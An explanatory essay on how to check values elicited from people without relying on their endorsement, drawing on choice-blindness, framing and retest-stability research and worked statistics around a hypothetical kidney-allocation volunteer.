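# Validation Criteria for Elicited Values That Do Not Rest on Self-Report

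## What it means to check an elicited value, and why the person's agreement is not enough

An elicited value is a statement or numerical model of what a person cares about, drawn from that person's answers, choices, interviews or records of behaviour. Opinion pollsters elicit values, as do economists who ask what people would pay for cleaner air and doctors who ask patients which treatments they would accept. A language model can now read a few dozen of a person's decisions and write a sentence stating what seems to explain them. Someone then has to check the sentence, usually by showing it to the person and asking whether it is right.

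A person's agreement with an elicited value is weaker evidence than it seems, because people agree rather easily with descriptions of themselves, including wrong ones. Asking whether they agree takes little effort and feels respectful, but the answer settles so little that it is worth using five other checks that don't depend on it.

### Ways of eliciting a value

The most familiar instrument is the questionnaire. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave passers-by in a park an ordinary one, with 12 moral statements to rate from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). One statement was that a society should put its citizens' welfare ahead of their personal integrity. The rating is the elicited value, so the researcher's wording of the statement matters a great deal.

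With pairwise choices the person never states a value at all. She picks between two options, many times over, and a program works backwards to what she must care about. The standard model gives every option a score,

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a fact about the option (the size of a home, the traffic outside it) and each w is the weight the person puts on that fact. The program looks for the weights that best account for her picks. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, fitted models of this type to 100 choices per person between homes or between films. The plain weighted sum turned out to be the best description of only 40% of people. The others took shortcuts, such as deciding everything on one attribute. So a set of fitted weights already contains a guess about how the person decides.

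Interviews let people explain themselves in their own words, but the interviewer chooses the follow-up questions and writes the summary. A language model can instead summarize questionnaire answers, choices or an interview transcript in a general statement.

### Ana and the sixty pairs

Ana, a hypothetical volunteer, is shown 60 pairs of kidney patients and says which patient in each pair should get the one available kidney. For each patient, she sees their age, how many years they have waited, and how many more years they would probably live with the transplant. Each of her answers is a case judgement, an answer about what should be done in one particular case. A program built on a language model reads all 60 judgements and infers a principle, a general statement meant to account for them: "years of life gained outweigh years waited". Ana reads the principle and says it sounds right.

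In the weighted sum, the principle means that Ana's weight on a year gained is larger than her weight on a year waited. Some pairs of patients test this directly. Say the first patient would gain 10 years and has waited 1, while the second would gain 6 and has waited 5. The first would gain four more years but has waited four fewer, so if the two are the same age and Ana picks the first, a year gained must have the larger weight in the model.

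But suppose that in most of the 60 pairs the patient with more years to gain was also the younger one, as would often happen with real patients. Then Ana may have been favouring the young, and her answers would look much the same. Two different values fit her answers, and so far the only reason to prefer one is that Ana thought it sounded right.

Psychologists distinguish between a measure's reliability and its validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error, so a reliability of 0.8 means that a fifth of the variation is noise. Validity is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid. If Ana is really favouring the young, a program meant to score her concern for years gained might return the same number every week and still be measuring something else. But a measure whose scores are all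 noise cannot be valid.

Endorsement is the person's own verdict that an elicited value describes them correctly. The five tests omit only this verdict, so Ana doesn't have to read a description of herself and confirm it. The tests still depend entirely on what people say and choose. When Ana judges a 61st pair, she is reporting what she thinks, and nobody could test a claim about her values without evidence of this kind.

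### What a "yes" is worth

The strength of Ana's yes as evidence depends on how often she would agree with a correct description and how often she would agree with a wrong one. Suppose these rates are 95% and 70%. Someone who started at even odds that the principle is right should then end up at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. That is a small gain from what many projects treat as the final check. The first rate is presumably high, and most of the research on self-knowledge bears on the second.

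Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raised the classic doubts about self-report in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, arguing that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their best-known study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked directly.

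A less famous study in the same paper is closer to Ana's situation. Students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own reactions mostly consult a shared theory about what would plausibly cause such a reaction. "Years of life gained" is a plausible reason for giving someone a kidney, so Ana might accept it just because it is plausible, as might a stranger who had never seen her answers.

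The paper has well-known weaknesses, several of which it lists itself. The researchers picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish, and people who named some other cause may have been right about that cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a recent philosophical reply, adds that the stocking case is about the psychological causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding, so failing to identify the causes does not discredit introspection. This may well be a sound defense of introspection, but it gives less support to endorsement, because the sentence Ana approved is a claim about what drove her answers.

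A person may also agree with a stated value because it is vague. The psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then handed each of them the same text, presented as an individual profile. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Forer published the result in 1949 and called this the fallacy of personal validation. It is now known as the Forer effect or Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a description as specially true of oneself when it would fit almost anybody. Ana's principle is more definite than a horoscope, but it still leaves open how much a year gained outweighs a year waited, and whether it still does for someone who has waited a decade. She might have agreed just as readily with "long waits deserve priority unless the difference in benefit is large".

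### Choice blindness

Forer's students had no earlier statement of their own to compare with the profile. Ana does, but people can fail to notice when someone reverses a choice they have just made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues tested this in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographed faces, asked which was more attractive, and then asked them to explain their choice while looking at the chosen photograph. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected face. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants called out only 13% of the swaps. In most of the others, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers named this choice blindness, and *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes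 it as replicated across a variety of domains.

The study of moral attitudes is more relevant here because it tested values rather than preferences among strangers' faces. It used the park questionnaire described above. The 160 participants wrote their ratings on a clipboard and turned the page. A slip carrying some of the original statements then stuck to the back of the board, exposing reversed versions next to the participant's unchanged ratings. Someone who had agreed that government surveillance of e-mail ought to be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it ought to be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out three answers, two of them reversed, restated each one ("so you do agree that…?") and asked them to explain it.

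- Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, counting those who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong.
- 69% accepted at least one of their two reversals.
- 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, in the judgement of three raters who did not know what that view had been.

People missed reversals even of strong opinions. The reversals they missed had moved their position by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and about a third of reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was at an end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals. Politically active people, however, noticed more of them when the statements were about current issues.

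This study comes close to measuring the rate we need for Ana's case, which is how often people accept a wrong account of their own values. Participants accepted about 53% of statements that were the exact opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. If they would have accepted every accurate statement, a yes would raise the probability that a statement is accurate from 50% to about 65%. This estimate is rough, because accepting a rating in conversation differs from judging a principle that somebody has inferred. It may also make endorsement look like better evidence than it is, because an exact opposite should be the easiest error to spot, and the likely error about Ana (inferring that she values youth when she values years gained) is much closer to the truth.

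Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, a preprint from March, applied the method to the kind of judgement that companies collect to train language models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one in each pair. After four of the 20 choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their selection, and asked why they had preferred it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant picked a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

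The 91% figure warrants caution because the sample is small and language models did the coding. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the written justification matched the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests that some memory of the choice survived. Only 21% clearly took up the content of the substituted answer. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps at some point. Participants also had little stake in the texts. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so many of them may have had almost no preference to begin with, and the result is weak evidence about convictions such as who should get a kidney.

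A more general objection to this literature is that people may notice the swap and keep quiet. Grassi and colleagues tested this by running a computerised version of the task with 64 people and measuring their pupils. Afterwards, they revealed the trick and asked participants to point out the swapped pairs. Participants identified about 65% of the swaps that had gone unreported at the time. The figure was 83% for colour photographs and 29% for black-and-white faces. Pupils widened on unreported swaps too, as they do when people are surprised. Some participants said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Most of those who never spoke up had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

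This is a serious correction to the claim that people are blind to their own choices, at least where the options are easy to tell apart. It is less clear how far the correction applies to moral attitudes. Hall and colleagues had also questioned people afterwards, with increasingly pointed hints, and few more reported a suspicion, though the researchers asked only those who reported one to point out the altered statements. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use magic tricks.

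The correction hardly helps with endorsement, though. Eight of the ten participants who never reported a swap said they had gone along and supplied reasons for the picture they had not chosen. Wu makes the same point about annotation, where someone who notices but does not object leaves the same record as someone who never noticed. If Ana finds the sentence slightly off but assumes the program must be right, her "sounds right" goes into the file like any other.

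Asking Ana whether she agrees with the principle may also change what she values. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping the faces people had chosen affected their later choices, and reversing their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. Grassi and colleagues suspect that ordinary changes of mind and fading memory explain such results. Either way, a simple precaution is to show Ana the principle only after the other tests are done.

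### The case for asking anyway

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a task much like Ana's. Participants in studies by Morris and colleagues made 100 choices, then reported how much each of nine attributes had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with the weights they had fitted to the choices. The average correlation within a person was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. A shared theory of what people generally want cannot explain all of this accuracy, because other participants who saw a person's choices and were paid for correct guesses estimated that person's weights clearly less well than the person had. The 1977 account therefore looks too pessimistic about how well people can report what mattered in their choices.

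So people can know a good deal about what moves them. Ana's case differs from this one in a few ways. These participants had to produce the weights themselves, one attribute at a time, so they could not simply agree with a finished sentence. They were told to watch how they were choosing. They were also picking homes and films, and Morris and colleagues warn that people may have motives for not seeing, or not admitting, what drives their choices about other people. The main difficulty is that accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could explain at most about a quarter of that variation by how a person chose, how well the model fitted and how well the person understood the questions. Questionnaires about how much insight people believe they have showed no reliable link with accuracy. Ana may know herself well, but we can't tell that from her saying so.

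All of this treats endorsement as evidence, but some endorsement may work more like consent. A patient who signs a consent form is giving consent, not reporting consent that already existed. Suppose someone shows Ana that her answers track age, and she replies that age is no reason to give anyone a kidney and that she does not want it to count. Her reply would be false as a description of her 60 answers, but it also states what she is prepared to endorse, and it is hard to see who could overrule her on that. On some theories, her endorsing it is part of what makes it her value.

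This seems right, and it is a reason not to drop endorsement altogether. But "sounds right" is still not enough, because this kind of authority presumably requires that Ana understood the statement and considered what it would commit her to. The people in the park accepted a view and its opposite within minutes, and they cannot have been bound by both. Even a considered endorsement would not settle the factual question, because Ana can sincerely adopt a principle that her past answers did not follow and her future answers will not follow.

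### Five tests, in order of how much they change

Each of the five tests checks the value from the first session against something Ana says or does under altered conditions. The tests differ in how much has changed since that session.

| Test | What changes between elicitation and check | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Stability on repetition | Time, and whatever happened to her in it | She judges some of the same pairs again a few weeks later |
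| Consistency under reframing | The wording, order or format, with the same things at stake | She sees the same patients, with years lost without the kidney in place of years gained with it |
| Agreement between elicitation methods | The whole instrument | She divides 100 points among the considerations, or talks to an interviewer |
| Persistence after counterarguments | What she has heard and thought about | She hears the best case for patients who have waited longest, then judges more pairs |
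| Prediction of later choices | The cases themselves, and possibly the stakes | The principle has to forecast her answers on pairs the program never saw, or her votes on a real committee |

Passing a check further down the table is stronger evidence for the elicited value, but a failure there is harder to interpret. If Ana reverses her choice on an identical pair after ten minutes, carelessness or a near tie is enough to explain it. If her votes on a hospital committee a year later go against the principle, the principle may have been wrong from the start. She may also have changed her mind, given way to her colleagues, or found that real patients differ in ways that the three facts on the screen left out.

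## Stability when the same question is asked again

A few weeks after her first session, Ana judges 20 of her 60 pairs again. She picks the same patient as before in 17 of them, so her retest agreement (the share of repeated questions she answers the same way both times) is 85%. This figure means little until we know how consistent other people are on such questions and whether her three reversals were mistakes or changes of mind.

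### Running the second session

*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) sets out three conditions for a fair retest. Nothing should happen between the sessions that gives the person a reason to change her answer. She should not remember the question. And the people who drop out before the retest should have answers no more or less stable than those of the people who return. A long gap helps people forget, but it also gives them time to learn something new or drop out, so no length of gap is ideal.

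One solution is to ask again within minutes and disguise the repeat. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, gave people five choices, each between two political candidates, two housing developments or two other options described by lists of attributes. The sixth choice repeated the first, with the two options swapped left to right. None of the 9,472 people in their surveys reported noticing a repeat.

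*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) used longer gaps between repeats. People online chose which of two patients should get a kidney, 60 times a session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. To make the repeated pairs look different, the researchers randomly swapped the patients' sides and shuffled the order of their features. They excluded any session in which someone gave the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten. In the second of the two studies, people had to confirm each choice, and they changed their answer on fewer than 2% of the repeated pairs, so misplaced clicks probably explain few of the reversals between sessions.

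Randomly swapping the patients' sides also catches people who answer out of habit. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand patient would look perfectly stable if the positions were fixed, but with random swapping she picks the same patient only about half the time.

### Scoring the answers

For a pair of patients shown more than twice, Boerstler and colleagues define response stability as the percentage of a person's answers that went to the patient that person chose more often. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten scores 80%.

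The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who answers at random will usually do better than that. Ten coin tosses rarely split five and five, and whichever side comes up more often counts as the person's usual answer. There are 252 ways for ten tosses to split evenly, and the average score from random answering is

1/2 + 252/2¹¹ ≈ 62%.

With only six repeats it is about 66%. A score of 80% is therefore less impressive than it looks.

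Response stability also tends to be higher than retest agreement for the same behaviour. If a person picks the same patient 86% of the time, two of her answers chosen at random will agree only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Two studies can therefore report figures ten points apart for equally consistent people if one measures response stability and the other measures retest agreement.

Another difficulty is that agreement may be high just because almost everybody gives the same answer. Suppose 95% of people say yes to a question on each occasion. Then about 90% would agree with themselves even if nobody's second answer had anything to do with their first. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

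κ = (A − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ),

where A is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a validation framework for synthetic research, includes both raw agreement and kappa for repeated questions. With the sides shuffled, Ana would agree with herself about half the time by chance, so her kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.7.

### How often people reverse themselves

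Boerstler and colleagues analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in the other, after excluding those who had answered fewer than half of the questions. They had designed three of the six repeated pairs to be easy, and on these people departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time or less. On the pairs that divided the participants, they did so 10–14% of the time according to the paper's tables, or 10–18% according to its abstract. Some people always gave the same answer to a contested pair, while a few split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

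The near-perfect stability on easy pairs is weak evidence about anyone's values. About 99% of all choices on those pairs went to the same patient, so a stranger could have reproduced Ana's answers about as well as she could. If her 20 repeated pairs were mostly easy ones, 85% would be a poor result.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with up to five sessions and eight facts about each patient, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, each of whom saw every repeated pair six to ten times. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Random answering would have produced 34–38%, so the rate for the least consistent pair was a little over half what random answering would give.

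Close calls seem to explain much of the instability. In both studies, the researchers estimated how much weight each person put on each feature and scored the two patients in each pair. People reversed themselves more often when the scores were closer. The number of features on which the patients differed mattered much less. In the smaller study, the patients in one easy pair differed on all five features, and people were still 99% stable on it. Rushing did not cause the reversals. On the contested pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 11–14 seconds on average, compared with 9–10 seconds for the others. Keswani and colleagues also found slightly lower stability among people who took longer.

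The method may explain some of the link between close calls and reversals in the larger study. The standard model fits smaller weights to inconsistent answers, so every pair looks like a closer call for an inconsistent person. But Boerstler and colleagues rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, which should remove this problem, and still found a clear link (a rank correlation of 0.54).

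Ana's answers to close calls reveal the most about how she trades a year gained against a year waited, but they are also her least repeatable, which is a problem for anyone trying to elicit her values. Boerstler and colleagues add that a person who is indifferent between two patients may choose a different one each time without having changed her values.

People do not seem to change their answers to questions about kidneys unusually often. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published experiments in political science and found retest agreement of 73–81% within the same survey. Jenke and King found that, across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, which means 77% agreement. These figures are close to the 76% agreement that a response stability of 86% implies.

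Choices that involve trade-offs seem harder to repeat. Clayton and colleagues ran another survey twice, about a week apart. People repeated 79.5% of their choices between candidates, but 87–97% of their answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions about party and policy. Ana might also be more consistent if someone simply asked her whether younger patients should have priority. But Clayton and colleagues expect such abstract questions to be less valid, because people making real decisions have to weigh several things at once.

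### Whether the same rule comes out twice

The principle that Ana approved came from all 60 of her answers, so we also need a measure of whether a second session would produce the same principle. To measure this, called model stability, the researchers fit a separate model to each session's answers, have both models predict the person's choices on a large common set of pairs, and calculate how often the predictions agree. Because the comparison uses the models' predictions, the two sessions can use mostly different pairs.

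Boerstler and colleagues fitted random forests, models that combine many decision trees, to individual sessions. Two models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73–75%. That would mean people resemble themselves across sessions only about six percentage points more than they resemble strangers.

Someone might reasonably object that this comparison is limited because the two figures rest on different amounts of data. The researchers trained each model on all of a person's sessions when comparing different people, but on only one session when comparing a person with themselves. Models trained on less data are less stable, so the real difference between self and stranger is presumably larger than the measured one.

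The researchers also simulated a perfectly consistent judge who, in the second study, favoured whoever had waited longest, then whoever had more elderly dependents, and so on. Models fitted to different batches of this judge's answers agreed 88–89% of the time, so the difficulty of learning a rule from 60 answers accounts for more than half of the shortfall from 100%. Boerstler and colleagues took the rest as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But a real person who kept the same rule and made occasional random errors would also produce models that disagree more than the simulated judge's. Adding errors to the simulated answers at the rate seen in people would have made a fairer baseline.

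Keswani and colleagues used simpler models and corrected the agreement for chance, much as kappa does. They found that a person's models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. The effect is small but interesting, because random error has no obvious reason to increase with the gap. The five sessions spanned a little over eight days on average, so the study could not measure slower changes.

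In Ana's case, the program could write a new principle from her second-session answers alone. It should also be run more than once on the same set of answers, because a language model may word its principle differently, or even choose a different one, each time, and that variation should not be attributed to Ana.

### What 85% agreement implies for prediction

Retest agreement also helps to show how well anyone could predict Ana's answers. Suppose she has a settled view about each pair and that, whenever she answers, she gives that view with probability p. Her two answers agree if both match her view or if neither does:

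agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Setting agreement to 0.85 and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.85 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.92.

A perfect predictor, one that always gave Ana's settled view of a pair, would therefore match about 92% of her answers in a new session. This is higher than the 85% agreement between her own two sessions because a retest compares two sets of answers that both contain errors, while the perfect predictor makes none. A program that predicts 85% of her answers can still be improved.

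Clayton and colleagues use the same equation to estimate how often survey answers fail to match people's preferences. Agreement of 75% implies an error rate of about 15%. They also show that these errors shrink the measured effect of each attribute to its true effect multiplied by 1 minus twice the error rate. Ana's error rate is about 8%, so a feature that shifted her choices by 30 percentage points would appear to shift them by about 25.

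The 92% depends on some assumptions that may well be false. One is that Ana is equally likely to slip on every pair. At the other extreme, she might be certain about 14 of the pairs and choose at random on the other six. She would then reverse herself on about three of the 20, as she did, but a perfect predictor would get only the 14 and about half of the six right, or 85%. If her errors are uneven, the ceiling lies between the two figures. The kidney studies suggest that they are uneven, since people reversed themselves far more on close calls. Clayton and colleagues found little variation between combinations of attributes in realistic surveys, but they averaged over many people, and a pair that is a close call for Ana may be easy for someone else.

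The calculation also assumes that Ana's errors in the two sessions are independent. If she recognised ten of the pairs and repeated her old answers from memory, all three reversals came from the other ten. Her agreement on those was 70%, which puts p at about 0.82. Genuine changes of mind, by contrast, make the estimate too low. If one of her three reversals was a real change, leaving that pair out raises p to about 0.94.

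Even if all of the assumptions hold, 20 pairs are too few for a precise estimate. When 17 of 20 pairs agree, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 64% to 95%, which corresponds to a ceiling between about 76% and 97%. With 200 pairs and the same agreement rate, the range for the ceiling would narrow to roughly 88–94%.

Repeating the question can also improve the elicited value. If Ana judged each pair three times and the program used her majority answer, that answer would match her settled view about 98% of the time, again assuming equal and independent errors. This would not help with pairs on which she has no settled view.

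### Telling random error from a change of mind

Survey researchers have argued for decades over whether random error comes from people having no real opinions or from badly written questions. Jenke and King find both explanations insufficient and argue that much of the randomness is part of how people decide. They rewrote four questions from a national election survey to fix known flaws, and people's consistency did not change significantly. In another experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote in four separate races. Anyone trying to pick the better candidate each time should choose A in all four, but 45% of people did not. Across eight experiments of this kind, an average of about half did not.

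Some of these voters may have been hedging, since splitting four votes can feel safer than casting them all the same way. But the experiments make it plausible that Ana could understand the question, have a definite leaning, and still sometimes choose the other patient. The ceiling is the same whether p describes how often she reports a settled view or how strongly she leans.

A considered change should look different from random error, though it takes more than two answers to see the difference. One clue is whether the reversals tend to go in the same direction. Suppose each of Ana's 20 pairs sets a patient with more years to gain against one who has waited longer. If her views have not changed, she is as likely to err in the first session and correct herself in the second as the reverse, so about half her reversals should favour the patient who has waited longer. If all three of her reversals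 do, that is only weak evidence of a change, because three random reversals all go the same way a quarter of the time. Eight random reversals would all go the same way less than 1% of the time.

A third session is more informative. If a reversal was random error, Ana's third answer is equally likely to match either of the earlier two. If she changed her mind and is as consistent as before, her third answer should match the second about 92% of the time. The probability that she repeats her newer answer on all three reversed pairs is about 78% if she changed her mind on all three, compared with 12.5% if all three reversals were random error.

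Researchers can also check whether prediction gets worse with time. Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by whether their answers and their fitted models were relatively stable. Networks trained on each person's own answers had error rates 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an older language model trained on everyone's answers together. Random error alone could explain these gaps. But for people unstable on both measures, the errors of a network trained on one session also grew as they answered more questions, significantly so in three of four comparisons. Constant random error would not cause that growth, so at least some of these people were probably drifting.

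Another possible sign of change is a simpler rule. Keswani and colleagues measured how evenly the eight features contributed to each person's fitted model. Over the sessions, people with relatively stable answers came to rely more on their most important feature. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have got tired and stopped reading the other features. To find out, researchers could give them a short session after a proper rest and see whether the neglected features start to count again.

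The same paper reports that people who were unstable on both measures greatly changed the importance they gave to features over time, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and total change. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only go up, and it would rise even if people answered at random. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show why a particular person changed, and they call for data on people's reasons.

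Asking for reasons brings back the problem with self-report, since people in the choice-blindness experiments readily explained choices they had not made. Ana's reasons are more useful if they can be tested. If she explains that she had not appreciated what five more years of dialysis would be like, she should also favour patients with long waits more than she used to in pairs she has never seen, including pairs the researchers did not have in mind when they asked her. The researchers should ideally collect those judgements before showing her the reversals, because she may otherwise try to live up to her explanation. If the change holds up, the original principle needs updating, though whether the new value is as much her own as the old one is a separate question.

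### Values over years

Psychologists who study values with questionnaires find considerable stability over much longer periods. Many use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which originally distinguished ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, people read short descriptions of a person and rate how similar that person is to them. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave it to 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. The correlations between scores from one round and the next averaged 0.69 for the first interval and 0.77 for the second.

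These are rank-order correlations, which measure whether the people who cared most about security still care most years later. They don't measure whether everyone has come to care more. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* followed 465 high-school students for three years and found medium to high rank-order stability, even though the average importance of several values shifted. A student could keep the same rank on benevolence while it became less important to her and everyone else. Ana's principle is about how she weighs one thing against another, so her rank among other people would be the wrong thing to track.

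*Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found a similar result with scales other than Schwartz's. Rank-order stability over three years was nearly as high for values as for personality traits. Values measured this way last for years, even though people reverse a quarter of their choices within minutes. Part of the reason for the difference is that questionnaire scores combine several answers, so random errors partly cancel out. Broad questions may also leave people fewer close calls. Research on attitudes to risk shows a similar contrast, with questionnaire scores steadier than choices between gambles.

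Long-term stability could also come from a fixed self-image. A person who thinks of herself as generous may give the same answers for years, however she behaves. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* offers some evidence against this, because other people's ratings of a person's values were no less stable over three years than the person's own. Friends and relatives have fixed impressions too, but their consistency does not depend on the person remembering what she said about herself.

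### Steady answers for the wrong reasons

Ana could look more stable than she is, most obviously because she remembers her earlier answers. Clayton and colleagues repeated only one question in each set, among several similar ones. People in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues saw the same six kidney pairs up to 20 times, which gave them more chances to recognise the pairs. Shuffling the features helps, but people may still remember a patient with an unusual combination of facts.

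A crude rule produces even steadier answers. If Ana always gave the kidney to the younger patient, she could score 20 out of 20 by reading only the patients' ages. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people whose answers and models were stable tended to have simpler models from the start, and their choices were also easier to predict. This may reflect clear convictions, but researchers who keep only the most stable participants or elicited values will tend to select for simplicity.

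The people with the steadiest answers also did not describe themselves best. When Keswani and colleagues asked people to rate how much each feature had influenced them, the ratings differed most from the fitted models in the groups with stable answers, apparently because those people named more features than they used. The difference between groups was barely significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

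Repeating the same pairs also repeats any flaws in them. In Ana's pairs, the younger person usually also gained more years, so even if she gave the same answer to every pair both times, her answers would not show whether she cares about youth or years gained.

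## Consistency when the same choice is described differently

The next test describes the same patients in different words to check whether Ana is responding to the patients or to the wording. A retest cannot show this because it changes neither. The new test relies on invariance, the requirement that a person choose the same option under any two descriptions that present the same options with the same consequences. In symbols, if d₁ and d₂ are two such descriptions and C(d) is what the person picks after reading d, then C(d₁) = C(d₂).

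The best-known violation comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain program. A second group chose between the same programs, described by the number of deaths instead. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain program.

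### How many people a change of wording affects

Each student saw only one wording, so no student gave inconsistent answers. We can work out only a range for how many would have done so if they had seen both. Out of every 100 people, 72 choose the certain program when they read about lives saved and 22 choose it when they read about deaths. If those 22 are all among the 72, 50 people change their answer. If all 22 would have gambled under the first wording, 94 change, 72 in one direction and 22 in the other.

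Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that studies cannot accurately measure how much framing affects moral judgements by showing each framing to different people. They instead gave the same people differently framed versions of moral questions, covering four types of framing, and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

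The disease problem is an extreme example. Across 146 experiments on moral judgement with almost 50,000 participants, switching between positive and negative wording had an average effect of about half a standard deviation when different people saw the two wordings. Correcting for journals' preference for striking results lowers the estimate to 0.22 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, these effects would shift the answers by roughly 20 and 9 percentage points.

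On a fairly optimistic reading of these averages, about 80% of moral judgements in the usual framing studies would have been the same under either wording, which would make the typical judgement reasonably reliable. But the figure comes mostly from differences between groups, so it misses people whose judgements would change in opposite directions. It is also an average over many questions, and Ana's close calls are presumably more sensitive to wording than the rest.

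Expertise does not seem to make people's judgments much more consistent. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem and several versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether someone may kill one person to stop a runaway trolley from killing five. The philosophers were at least as sensitive to framing and to the order of the cases as academics from other fields. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce either effect. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous by researchers in this area, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings on order.

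An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), is more worrying for anyone eliciting principles. Philosophers judged cases in different orders and were then asked about related general principles, and the order substantially influenced which principles they endorsed. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. If the last few pairs Ana judged included some large differences in years gained, this alone might have made "years of life gained outweigh years waited" sound right to her.

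### Testing one person

In Ana's first session, every screen showed how many years each patient would gain with the kidney. To test whether reframing changes her choices, the researchers choose 40 of these pairs of patients and divide them at random into two sets of 20. A few weeks later, they show her one set as before and the other with the years each patient would lose without the kidney. They mix the two sets so she cannot easily tell what is being compared.

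The unchanged pairs are a control for ordinary instability. Suppose Ana reverses herself on 3 of the 20 unchanged pairs (15%), as she did in her retest, and on 7 of the 20 reworded pairs (35%). If we simply subtract, the rewording accounts for 20 percentage points of the second rate.

The subtraction slightly understates the effect, because a random slip can hide a change that the wording caused. Let r be the reversal rate on unchanged pairs, R the rate on reworded pairs, and f the share of pairs on which the new wording changes Ana's settled view. When the wording makes no difference, she reverses herself at the ordinary rate r. When it changes her view, she gives different answers unless a slip hides the change, which happens at the same rate r. So

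R = (1 − f)r + f(1 − r),

and therefore

f = (R − r) / (1 − 2r) = (0.35 − 0.15) / 0.70 ≈ 0.29.

On this estimate, the wording changed Ana's view of about six of the 20 pairs. The formula again assumes that she is equally likely to slip on every pair, and there are only 20 pairs in each set. If the wording had no effect and Ana reversed herself on ten of the 40 pairs, at least seven of those ten would fall among the reworded pairs about 14% of the time. With 100 pairs in each set, the same difference in reversal rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

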